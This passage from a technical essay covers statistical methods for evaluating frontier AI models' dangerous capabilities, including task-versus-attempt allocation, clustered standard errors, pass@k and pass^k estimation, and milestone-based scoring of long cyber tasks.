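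A common mistake is to treat all n × M runs as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the score was 48%. Pooling the 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3 points. As they added attempts, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although there were still only 20 tasks.

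In the invented test, the model solved tasks A, B and C every time, D once in six attempts and E never. Pooling the 30 runs gives a 95% interval of 46% to 81% for the average success rate. Treating each task's success rate as a single observation gives a standard error of 23 percentage points. With Student's t, which widens the margin for small samples, the 95% interval then runs from about 1% to beyond 100%, so the five tasks give almost no information about the model's average success rate at that level.

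### Thirty runs near the limit of a model's ability

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, shows a realistic pattern of difficulty. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects GPT-5 to succeed half the time on tasks of around this length.

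This example assumes that p is 100% on a third of the tasks, 0% on a third and 50% on the mixed third. The level average is then 50%, and the task-to-task variance is 1/3 × 0.5² + 1/3 × 0.5² + 1/3 × 0, or 1/6. Only the mixed tasks produce attempt noise, so the average of p(1 − p) is 1/3 × 0.25, or 1/12. With these values, the formula gives these standard errors.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
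|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, 10 attempts each | 30 | 0.24 |
| 5 tasks, 6 attempts each | 30 | 0.19 |
| 10 tasks, 3 attempts each | 30 | 0.14 |
| 15 tasks, 2 attempts each | 30 | 0.12 |
| 30 tasks, 1 attempt each | 30 | 0.09 |
| 5 tasks, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 0.18 |

With five tasks, going from six attempts per task to infinitely many lowers the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.18. Eight tasks with one attempt each would lower it slightly further, with eight runs in total.

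The same 30 runs give a typical standard error of about 0.05 for the average over just the five tasks in the test. So a report that uses this figure for a claim about the model's capability level understates the error by a factor of three to four.

The 50% figure for the mixed tasks is an assumption. If their success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error for five tasks with six attempts would rise slightly, to 0.20. On the other hand, some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solves may have a p below 100%, since METR makes six runs per task and a model with p = 90% would succeed in all six 53% of the time. More of the variation would then be attempt noise, and the standard error would be lower. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap between 0.19 and 0.09. The designs would be equally good only if p were 50% on every task, which METR's description rules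 out.

### How much of the variation lies between tasks

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a test of scientific discovery, provides the most detailed measurement of this split. In each task, an AI agent investigates a simulated system, called a world. The agent spends a limited budget on experiments and submits equations to predict the system's behavior. It solves the world if the predictions are accurate enough on hidden tests. The test has 80 worlds, four in each of 20 domains such as ecology and mechanics. Nine models each investigated every world once, giving 720 outcomes.

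Differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 41.5% of the variance of a single outcome, although the 95% interval is wide, from 19% to 56%, because there were so few domains. Differences between worlds in the same domain accounted for another 11.2%. Both are the same for every attempt at a given world, so repeating attempts at that world doesn't average them out. About 6% came from some agents being better suited to some domains, and the remaining 41% was specific to one agent on one world.

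That last part could come from luck or from a particular agent being reliably good at a particular world. To find out, Ji and colleagues gave four of the agents two more episodes on the same worlds. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated all 80 worlds, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 repeated one world per domain. Variation between episodes explained 63% of the agent-specific part for DeepSeek and Gemini, and all of it for GPT and Claude.

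The paper uses these figures to compare two ways to allocate about 80 episodes. Running 27 worlds three times each would make the variance of an agent's estimated solve rate 1.4 to 2.0 times as large as running all 80 worlds once. For the difference between two agents, the ratio would be 1.0 to 1.7, because a world that is hard for both agents lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Repeating worlds therefore reduces precision less when evaluators are ranking two models than when they are testing whether one model is above a threshold.

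The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of a single result's variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is also the correlation between two attempts at the same task. Running M tasks with n attempts each gives as precise an average score as running M × n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) tasks once each. As n grows, this equivalent number of tasks approaches M/ρ but never exceeds it.

Several other sources allow the same calculation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that the variance within problems was 0.28 times the variance between them on a coding benchmark. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, variation within tasks made up 34% of the total for a small coding agent. The results on 50 computer-use tasks in *cua-speedrun* imply a share of about 7%.

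| Test and agent | ρ | What 5 tasks with 6 attempts each are worth, in tasks with 1 attempt | The same with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 0.45 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.66 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small coding agent | 0.66 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
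| METR, GPT-5, mixed tasks taken as 50% | 0.67 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, several models | 0.78 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

In every row of the table, thirty runs on five tasks give about as much information as five to nine separate tasks. The top rows are probably the best guide to a model near the threshold of a test's hardest level, because GPT and Claude solved around half of the worlds they repeated. Results may sometimes vary even more between attempts. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 test points, but the evaluators had picked that model because they expected it to be unstable.

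Making a model less random to remove attempt noise can increase the task-to-task variance, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and evaluators set the model's sampling temperature (which controls how much its output varies) to zero. The model now always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question with a success probability above 50% right and the rest wrong. The task-to-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This moves the noise from the attempts to the tasks, so averaging over more attempts can no longer reduce it.

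### Why five variants of a task count for less than five tasks

The formula assumes that the M tasks are independent draws, but tasks at the hardest level often aren't, because adapting an existing task is quicker than building one from scratch. Five tasks may be variants of the same attack, come from the same author, or run on the same simulated network. A model that knows the attack or the author's habits will tend to solve several of them. A fault in the shared network, like the misconfigured router on Zero Energy, may also make all of them easier.

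Results on related tasks are correlated, though less strongly than repeated attempts at one task, so the same formula applies. If the results on any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, five variants with one attempt each give about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7, unrelated tasks. A hundred variants would give less than two unrelated tasks would. At a correlation of 0.2, five variants are equivalent to about 2.8 unrelated tasks.

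Miller brought the usual correction for this, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language-model tests. The method treats families of tasks, rather than individual tasks, as independent draws. For every pair of tasks in the same family, it multiplies the two results' differences from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of tasks, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the score. If a model tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If its results within a family are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

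The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on MGSM, a set of 2,500 mathematics questions made by translating 250 questions into different languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 unrelated ones. The standard error tripled on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage of text, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. A shared source doesn't always matter much, so its effect is worth checking.

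The domains in *UNSATZ* are families too. For these 20 domains alone, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's solve rate is 52.5% to 67.5%. When Ji and colleagues treat the domains as a sample from a wider range of possible domains, they get 46.3% to 73.8%. This second interval is about as wide as one would expect from 49 unrelated worlds.

Miller's correction is unreliable when a test has only a handful of families. Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulations with clustered questions, letting each cluster's success rate vary around an overall rate. In small tests, neither the usual interval nor the clustered one contained the overall rate as often as it should have. Only a Bayesian method that included the clusters in its model did so at every test size. The clustered formula has to use the few families in the test to estimate how much families differ, and like the usual formula, it gives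 a standard error of zero if every attempt fails.

Suppose a ceiling claim rests on a model failing all six attempts at each of five hard tasks. Thirty failures give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, but that bound is valid only for the average over those five tasks, not for the level as a whole. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the five repeat attempts at each task add no information, and the bound for the level is the one for five failures, 45%. With the kind of distribution Bowyer and colleagues used for their clusters, and a correlation of two thirds between attempts at the same task, the bound is about 29%. In either case, a developer who reports 9.5% for the level is giving a bound that is too low by a factor of three or more.

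### When more attempts are the better purchase

All of this concerns the level average. If the question is about one specific task, such as a close copy of the attack that people fear, other tasks are irrelevant and the whole budget should go to attempts at that one.

The same is true of a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. More runs help here because developers want to know whether their change improved the score on those 500 tasks. Pooling would overstate the error for a question like this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, four runs at each of 128 tasks had a standard error of 1.0 point for the average over those tasks, whereas the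 binomial formula gave 1.75. The binomial figure is too high for that average but too low for the average over all tasks of that kind, where the split between task and attempt variation implies a standard error of about 3.0 points.

Extra attempts are also valuable when success is rare on every task. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 10% across the level. Then ρ is only about 0.02, so nearly all the variation in results comes from chance differences between attempts, and five tasks with six attempts each are as informative as almost 28 tasks with one attempt each. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three attempts at each of 34 hard planning and optimisation tasks. It solved 11 of them at least once but only one every time, so an average single run solved between four and eight.

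An average success rate of 5% across the level can also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. More attempts at the same five tasks would then be useless. An evaluator who has seen only failures can't tell which situation applies, so it seems wise to use some of the budget for new tasks even when success looks rare.

Finally, new tasks may be expensive or impossible to get. The comparison of 5 × 6 with 30 × 1 counted only the runs, but somebody also has to write, build and check each task. If preparing a task costs C and an attempt costs c, the number of attempts per task that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

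√((average of p(1 − p)/τ²) × C/c).

On the coding benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the first ratio was 0.28, so repeating attempts became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. With METR's pattern, that ratio is 0.5. If preparing a task costs $16,800, which is 100 times the $168 reported for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the best number of attempts per task is about seven. A budget of $336,000 would then buy 18 tasks with seven attempts each, for a standard error of 0.100. On the same budget, the standard error would be 0.115 for 19 tasks with one attempt each and 0.106 for 15 tasks with 30 attempts each.

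The differences are small because the cost of building tasks dominates the budget. Evaluators therefore don't need to know the exact ratio, and three to ten attempts per task is a reasonable choice for tasks this expensive. If the model is due for release next week and only five tasks exist, a few attempts at each are still worth making. With METR's pattern, going from one attempt per task to six reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.19, but another hundred would reduce it only slightly more.

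Even where tasks are easy to add, it is useful to repeat at least some of them. With one attempt at each task, a score of 50% looks the same whether the model solves half the tasks reliably or all of them half the time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* argues for a second attempt mainly for this reason. Single runs can give an interval for the level, but they can't separate differences between tasks from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

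### Whether hand-picked tasks are a sample at all

The variance formula rests on the assumption that the tasks are random draws from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In practice, experts pick tasks that seem hard, that they know how to build and that a computer can check.

The *UNSATZ* worlds come closer to a random sample. A program generates them from random seeds, and the researchers used the first four worlds in each domain that passed the program's checks. Within a domain, then, the worlds are random draws from what the program can produce. But people chose the 20 domains, and differences between domains account for most of the variation in difficulty.

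Hand-picking tasks can bias a result in ways the standard error doesn't measure. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents did worse on messier tasks. Adding another hundred clean tasks would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too high for messy work.

Choosing tasks because a model fails them creates a different distortion. Suppose evaluators give the current model one attempt at each of many candidate tasks with METR's pattern of difficulty, and keep the ones it fails. Two thirds of the tasks they keep are ones it never solves, but the other third are mixed tasks it happened to fail. The same model would score about 17% on the resulting level the next time without having improved, and evaluators would mistake that 17% for progress when they tested its successor.

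Choosing tasks deliberately can work better than sampling them at random. If experts know the main types of attack and pick a task from each, the test can't miss a whole type by accident, and the real error may be smaller than the formula gives. In *UNSATZ*, the standard errors of the solve rates were 2.6 to 4.8 points with the domains held fixed, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 when Ji and colleagues treated the 80 worlds as independent draws. This only works if the chosen types cover what matters, which is a judgement about attacks and attackers that can't be made from statistics.

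It therefore seems best to read the interval for a hand-picked level as describing further tasks that the same people would write in the same way. The formula is still useful, because it shows how much the verdict depends on which few tasks they happened to write. Evaluators could also bring their tasks closer to a real sample by writing short descriptions of 50 hard tasks, which takes little work, and then building ten chosen at random. Having several teams write tasks independently would help too, as long as the analysis treats each team's tasks as a family.

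## Counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds (pass@k)

A model's score on a task has so far been its average success rate. Many published tests instead count a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k is the probability of that happening, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

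because the model misses the task only if all k attempts fail. A task with p = 5% therefore counts as solved 5% of the time at k = 1, 40% at k = 10 and 79% at k = 30.

### How k changes the verdict

Suppose p is 5% on each of the five hardest tasks in the invented test, and the evaluators declare that the model has reached the top level if it solves at least three of them.

| k | Chance of solving a given task | Average number solved out of 5 | Chance of a declared crossing |
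|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.0 | 32% |
| 30 | 79% | 3.9 | 93% |

The model and the tasks are the same in every row. The choice of k is therefore part of the threshold, so evaluators have to fix it in advance too.

The formula applies to one task at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The success probability p varied widely between problems. It was 90%, 17% and 0.5% on three that the paper prints, and at 0.5%, even 100 attempts produce a solution only about 39% of the time. If p had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

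Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. In the earlier example, a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50% and its pass@10 is 67%. Its pass@1,000 is also 67%, because more attempts don't help with the third it never solves.

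### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to run each task ten times and check whether any run succeeded. Chen and colleagues warn that this can have high variance. They instead make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that all failed. The formula gives the share of groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For Codex, n was 200 and k went up to 100.

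The first Mythos checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Those ten attempts contain 252 different groups of five, of which 21 consist entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. This estimator, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Putting the observed rate of 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. If the true solve rate is 5%, the method gives an average pass@10 of 28% from ten attempts, when the true value is 40%.

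Being right on average doesn't make it precise. When k equals n, the only possible group is the full set of attempts, so the estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% if none did. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the variance in this case as

(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n),

which is the variance of a single yes-or-no observation where "no" has probability (1 − p)^n. Thirty attempts at $168 each, the median cost reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, would come to about $5,000, and at k = 30 they would produce one yes or one no.

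Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so its estimated pass@10 is 100%. This estimate can be very misleading, because the 95% interval for p, the success rate per attempt, runs from 0.3% to 45%. That corresponds to a pass@10 between 2.5% and 99.7%.

More attempts per task make the estimate steadier. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance for any k up to n as the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

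w(r) × ((1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)),

where w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Groups that share many attempts tend to give the same answer, so averaging over them removes little noise. With p = 5% and k = 10, the formula gives these standard errors for one task.

| Attempts at the task (n) | Standard error of the pass@10 estimate |
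|---|---|
| 10 | 49 percentage points |
| 20 | 32 points |
| 30 | 26 points |
| 100 | 14 points |

Making many more than k attempts per task isn't always worthwhile, however. If p were 5% on every task at a level, the estimate of the level's pass@10 would have a standard error of about 16 points with 100 attempts spread over ten tasks, and about 15 points with the same number spread over five. The small advantage of using five tasks disappears once tasks differ much in difficulty, because five tasks then represent the level less well than ten. The extra attempts per task make most sense when no more tasks are available, which is common at the hardest level.

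Whatever n is, evaluators should publish the number of successes on each task. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts and one that succeeds 29 times both count as having solved the task at k = 30. The 95% intervals for p are 0.1% to 17% for the first and 83% to 99.9% for the second. (Stopping at the first success saves money but throws this information away, and the estimator above no longer applies.)

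### When all k attempts must succeed

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For one task it is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Milletarì and Kundu credit pass^k to τ-bench, a test of AI agents that use tools and talk to users.

Pass@k and pass^k diverge quickly as k grows. If a model solves a task on 50% of attempts, its pass@10 is 99.9%, while its pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts succeed, is 0.1%. Even a model that succeeds on 95% of attempts has only a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and a 21% chance of succeeding thirty times in a row.

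Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the more relevant measure if a harmful plan needs every one of several similar operations to work. Few published results are strong enough to support a claim about it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, so its estimated pass^5 is 100%. But the 95% interval for p, its success rate per run, extends down to 74%, and at that rate it would succeed five times in a row only 22% of the time. Its pass@2 would still be 93%, so the twelve runs are enough to show that Astra would very probably solve the range at least once in two tries, but not that it would solve it every time.

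Evaluators who look only at pass@k can miss an improvement between versions of a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost vanished at k = 20, while the estimates of pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) were still higher after training. The most likely explanation is that training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without adding many new ones.

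### Why adding tasks does not reveal pass@k beyond n

An evaluator who can run only ten attempts per task may still want to know what an attacker could do with a thousand. The estimator from Chen and colleagues is undefined when k is larger than n, the number of attempts per task, and a different estimator would not generally solve the problem. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n attempts per task determine a level's pass@k for every k up to n but, in general, for no larger k, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

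A small example shows why. Suppose the model makes two attempts at each task, and consider two possible levels:

- On level X, half the tasks are impossible for the model and it solves the other half with probability 20%.
- On level Y, it solves four fifths of the tasks with probability 5% and the remaining fifth with probability 30%.

On each level, the model fails both attempts on 82% of tasks, succeeds once on 16% and succeeds twice on 2%. Even with a million tasks, the results on the two levels would look the same. But with 30 attempts per task, the model would solve 50% of the tasks on level X and 83% on level Y.

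For any k, 1 − (1 − p)^k is a polynomial in p of degree k, so averaging it over tasks requires the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. With n attempts per task, we can estimate these averages only up to p^n. For example, two attempts per task cannot distinguish levels X and Y, which have the same average p (0.1) and the same average p² (0.02) but different averages of p³. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but does not provide an estimate of the next one.

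One exception is when the model either always or never solves each task. Two attempts per task are then enough, because no task gives a mixed result and only this pattern can produce such data. The theorem also applies only to a population of tasks. For a single task, p determines pass@k at every k, so the only difficulty is estimating p precisely, which can be very hard. After ten failures in ten attempts, p could still be as high as 26%, which would put pass@30 above 99.9%.

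To see how much this matters, Singh and Singh used public data in which Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones and assumed unlimited problems of the same kind. They calculated the range of failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with the results of only 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range left by 16 attempts | Highest value divided by lowest | Range left by 64 attempts |
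|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 2.2 | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | 71% |

The factor of more than 2,600 applies to the failure rate. The larger model's pass@1,000 on the MATH problems would be between 92% and nearly 100%, which is high either way. The smallest factor, 1.5, is for the CodeContests programming problems, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. That range makes it harder to judge whether a model has reached the hardest level than the MATH range does.

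With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to almost nothing in all four cases. Singh and Singh chose these cases deliberately and don't claim they are typical. In a constructed example, changing only the easier tasks, while keeping the number of hard tasks and the failure rate the same, changed the width of the range after 64 attempts by a factor of more than 10^16.

Having few tasks also adds ordinary sampling error. Singh and Singh allow for it with a deliberately cautious interval. They start with the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of tasks the model fails in all n attempts. To get the interval for the failure rate at k attempts, they raise the lower end to the power k/n and leave the upper end unchanged. If a model fails all six attempts at each of five hard tasks, the share of all tasks at that level that it would fail six times is between 48% and 100%, so its failure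 rate at k = 30 is between 2.5% and 100%. Pass@30 could therefore be anything from zero to 97.5%.

### Forecasts from a fitted curve

The limit applies to what the data can show without further assumptions. Forecasters add an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, and they have some evidence to guide that choice.

On any one task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But earlier experiments found that the average failure rate across a whole set of tasks often shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b (a power law). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small share of tasks with tiny success probabilities can produce this pattern. The model soon solves the easier tasks, so at large k nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest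 ones. For example, if p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or 9% at k = 10 and 1% at k = 100. A single task with p = 50% would have a failure rate of 0.1% at k = 10.

The power law holds only if enough tasks have success probabilities near zero. When testers tried to get harmful output from one Llama 3 model, they succeeded on every prompt within their budget, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities and calculating the curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the observed values of pass@k. On artificial data where the exponent b was known, this reduced the relative error in estimating it by about a factor of ten.

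Kazdan and colleagues improve on the method by assuming that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the family used earlier as a prior, and fitting it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They also give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest tasks matter most at large k. On the three problem sets they tested, their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. The line-drawing method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

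That is a good reason to use fitted forecasts when there are a hundred or more tasks. Singh and Singh checked Beta forecasts on their four cases, using 64 attempts per problem and no sampling error. All four forecasts of pass@1,000 were within about four percentage points of the estimates from the full data, but the GSM8K forecast understated the failure rate by a factor of at least 85. The model solved every GSM8K problem more than 20% of the time except one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000, and the smooth fitted curve didn't account for that problem. An error like this hardly affects an average, but it matters a great deal if the exceptional task is the attack people fear.

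Levels X and Y have identical results, so the assumed Beta distribution, fitted to those results, predicts the same pass@30 for both. The prediction is 73%, which is too high for X and too low for Y. The fit can't allow for a block of impossible tasks, because under any Beta distribution pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) adds a maximum that pass@k can reach, but that maximum must also be estimated.

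Levi also considers attempts that are not independent. If a model keeps returning to the same wrong idea, k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. In his formula, the effective number is the sum of i^(−κ) for i from 1 to k, where κ measures how strongly the attempts are related. With κ = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, 30 attempts count as about 9.6, and the chance of solving a task with p = 5% drops from 79% to 39%. Levi found that this formula and the one with varying difficulty both fitted real pass@k curves well, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

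Five hard tasks provide too little data to fit any of these curves or check the fit, so a forecast would mostly reflect the forecaster's assumption.

### Which k to choose

Developers have chosen different values of k. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists pass@30 for Anthropic's capture-the-flag cyber challenges and pass@12 for the ones in OpenAI's report on its models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies used smaller values in some other tests. OpenAI often used pass@1 for tests of self-improvement, and Anthropic used pass@5 for long-form virology questions. The comparison found no mention of repeated attempts in Google DeepMind's or Meta's tests.

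These choices make "solved" mean different things. A model has an even chance of solving a challenge under pass@12 if each attempt has a 5.6% chance of success, but under pass@30 a 2.3% chance per attempt is enough. A reader can't convert a pass@12 score into a pass@30 score without knowing how often the model succeeded on each challenge.

Effort can also change the count on a single set of problems. On the FrontierMath Erdős set, from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under a fixed budget and a reported five across all attempts. The count of five is better evidence of what Astra can do at all, but another model might have scored lower only because it had fewer tries, so the count of two is the better one to compare with models on the same budget.

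For dangerous capabilities, there is a strong argument for setting k to the number of tries a real actor could afford. A threshold is meant to describe what somebody could do with the model, and few determined attackers would give up after one failure. At $168 per run, $50,000 buys nearly 300 attempts, which would give a model with a pass@1 of only 1% a 95% chance of solving the task at least once.

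Evaluators who match k to the actor should also choose the sampling temperature for that k. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 at k = 1 but 0.8 at k = 100, because varied attempts are more useful when only one has to work. Evaluators who choose the temperature for single attempts and then calculate pass@100 will underestimate what a patient user could achieve.

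Repeated attempts help an actor only if they can tell which one worked. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k samples. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when each problem's own tests were used to pick a correct program from 100 samples. It solved only 44.5% when the chosen program was the one the model gave the highest average probability, not much better than the 37.7% it solved with a single attempt. An intruder usually knows when a break-in has succeeded, but somebody with 30 laboratory protocols may have to try each one to find out which works, so pass@30 would exaggerate the danger.

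A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. Suppose p is 5% and each failure has some chance of ending the whole campaign, for instance by alerting the defenders. The campaign may then end before any attempt succeeds.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 39% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

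With a 10% chance of being stopped, even unlimited attempts would succeed only 34% of the time, and the ordinary pass@30 is more than double that. This is a good reason not to treat pass@k with a large k as a prediction of real attacks. It is a weaker reason to test with k = 1, because attackers may be able to rehearse on their own copy of the target's software, where nobody notices a failure. They can also learn from each failure, whereas the pass@k formula gives every attempt the same chance of success.

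The cautious choice is therefore to set k to the number of attempts the actor could make in the most favourable realistic conditions, and to report pass@1 alongside pass@k. If the evaluators cannot make that many attempts, they should label any figure for that k as a forecast and state the assumption behind it.

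## Partial credit from milestones inside a task

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. The cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a model that gets through each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that slight improvements in an agent's error rate can dramatically raise its success on a long task. Evaluators who count only completed runs may see zeros for a long time and get little warning before the count rises.

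Measuring a low completion rate also takes many attempts. Suppose a task has two milestones, which are intermediate steps that evaluators can score separately, and the agent passes each one time in 20, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred attempts would have a 78% chance of producing no completions, and about 95 of them would end at the first milestone, giving no information about the second.

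### What an average of 22 steps leaves open

The simplest form of partial credit is to count the steps a model completes. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, so counting only full completions would not distinguish it from a model that fails at the first step.

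But an average step count is weak evidence of how often a model finishes. If ten runs of a 32-step task average 22 steps, all ten might have stopped at step 22, or six might have finished while the other four stopped at step 7. The average does limit the number of completions. A model that averages 16 steps can't have finished more than half its runs, and it may have finished none.

Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs. Those three account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's overall average is six steps higher than Opus 4.6's, and nearly five of those steps come from the three completed runs. Mythos Preview's average is also imprecise. Even if the seven failed runs had all stopped at the same step, the standard error would be 2.2 steps, and the 95% interval would run from about 17 to 27.

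Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that gets six steps further may have passed six easy steps, or one hard step followed by five easy ones. A run that ended at step 18 may also have run out of tokens before the model reached a step it couldn't do. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept completing more steps up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and has found more generally that fixed budgets cut off the longest and hardest tasks first.

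Milestone counts on their own don't give a better estimate of the completion rate than the share of runs that finish. Suppose ten runs start a task with four milestones. Eight pass the first, four of those pass the second, three of those pass the third, and all three pass the last. Multiplying the pass rates gives 8/10 × 4/8 × 3/4 × 3/3 = 3/10, which is the number of completions divided by the number of runs. This happens with any set of whole runs, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If no run finishes, the product is zero.

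One way around this is to assume that all 32 steps are equally hard. Opus 4.6's record of about 160 passed steps and ten failures would then imply a pass rate of 94% per step and a completion rate of 14%. But the average doesn't show that the steps are equally hard, and a single very hard step near the end would make 14% far too high.

### The milestone method

The alternative is to collect more data on the later steps. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way of doing this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. At each milestone they start the agent from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and run it several times. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the pass rates:

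P(whole task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

One of their tasks is to set up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, almost certainly in that order.

Suppose a cyber task has four milestones: enter a network, steal a password, reach a protected server and copy its data. The agent attempts each milestone ten times from a prepared state and passes 8, 5, 3 and 2 times. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%. If each milestone is a quarter of the work, these 40 short runs take about as much work as ten whole attempts. If the true rate were 2.4%, ten whole attempts would all fail 78% of the time. Using milestones reduces the standard error from 4.8 percentage points to 2.3, which is still about as large as the estimate.

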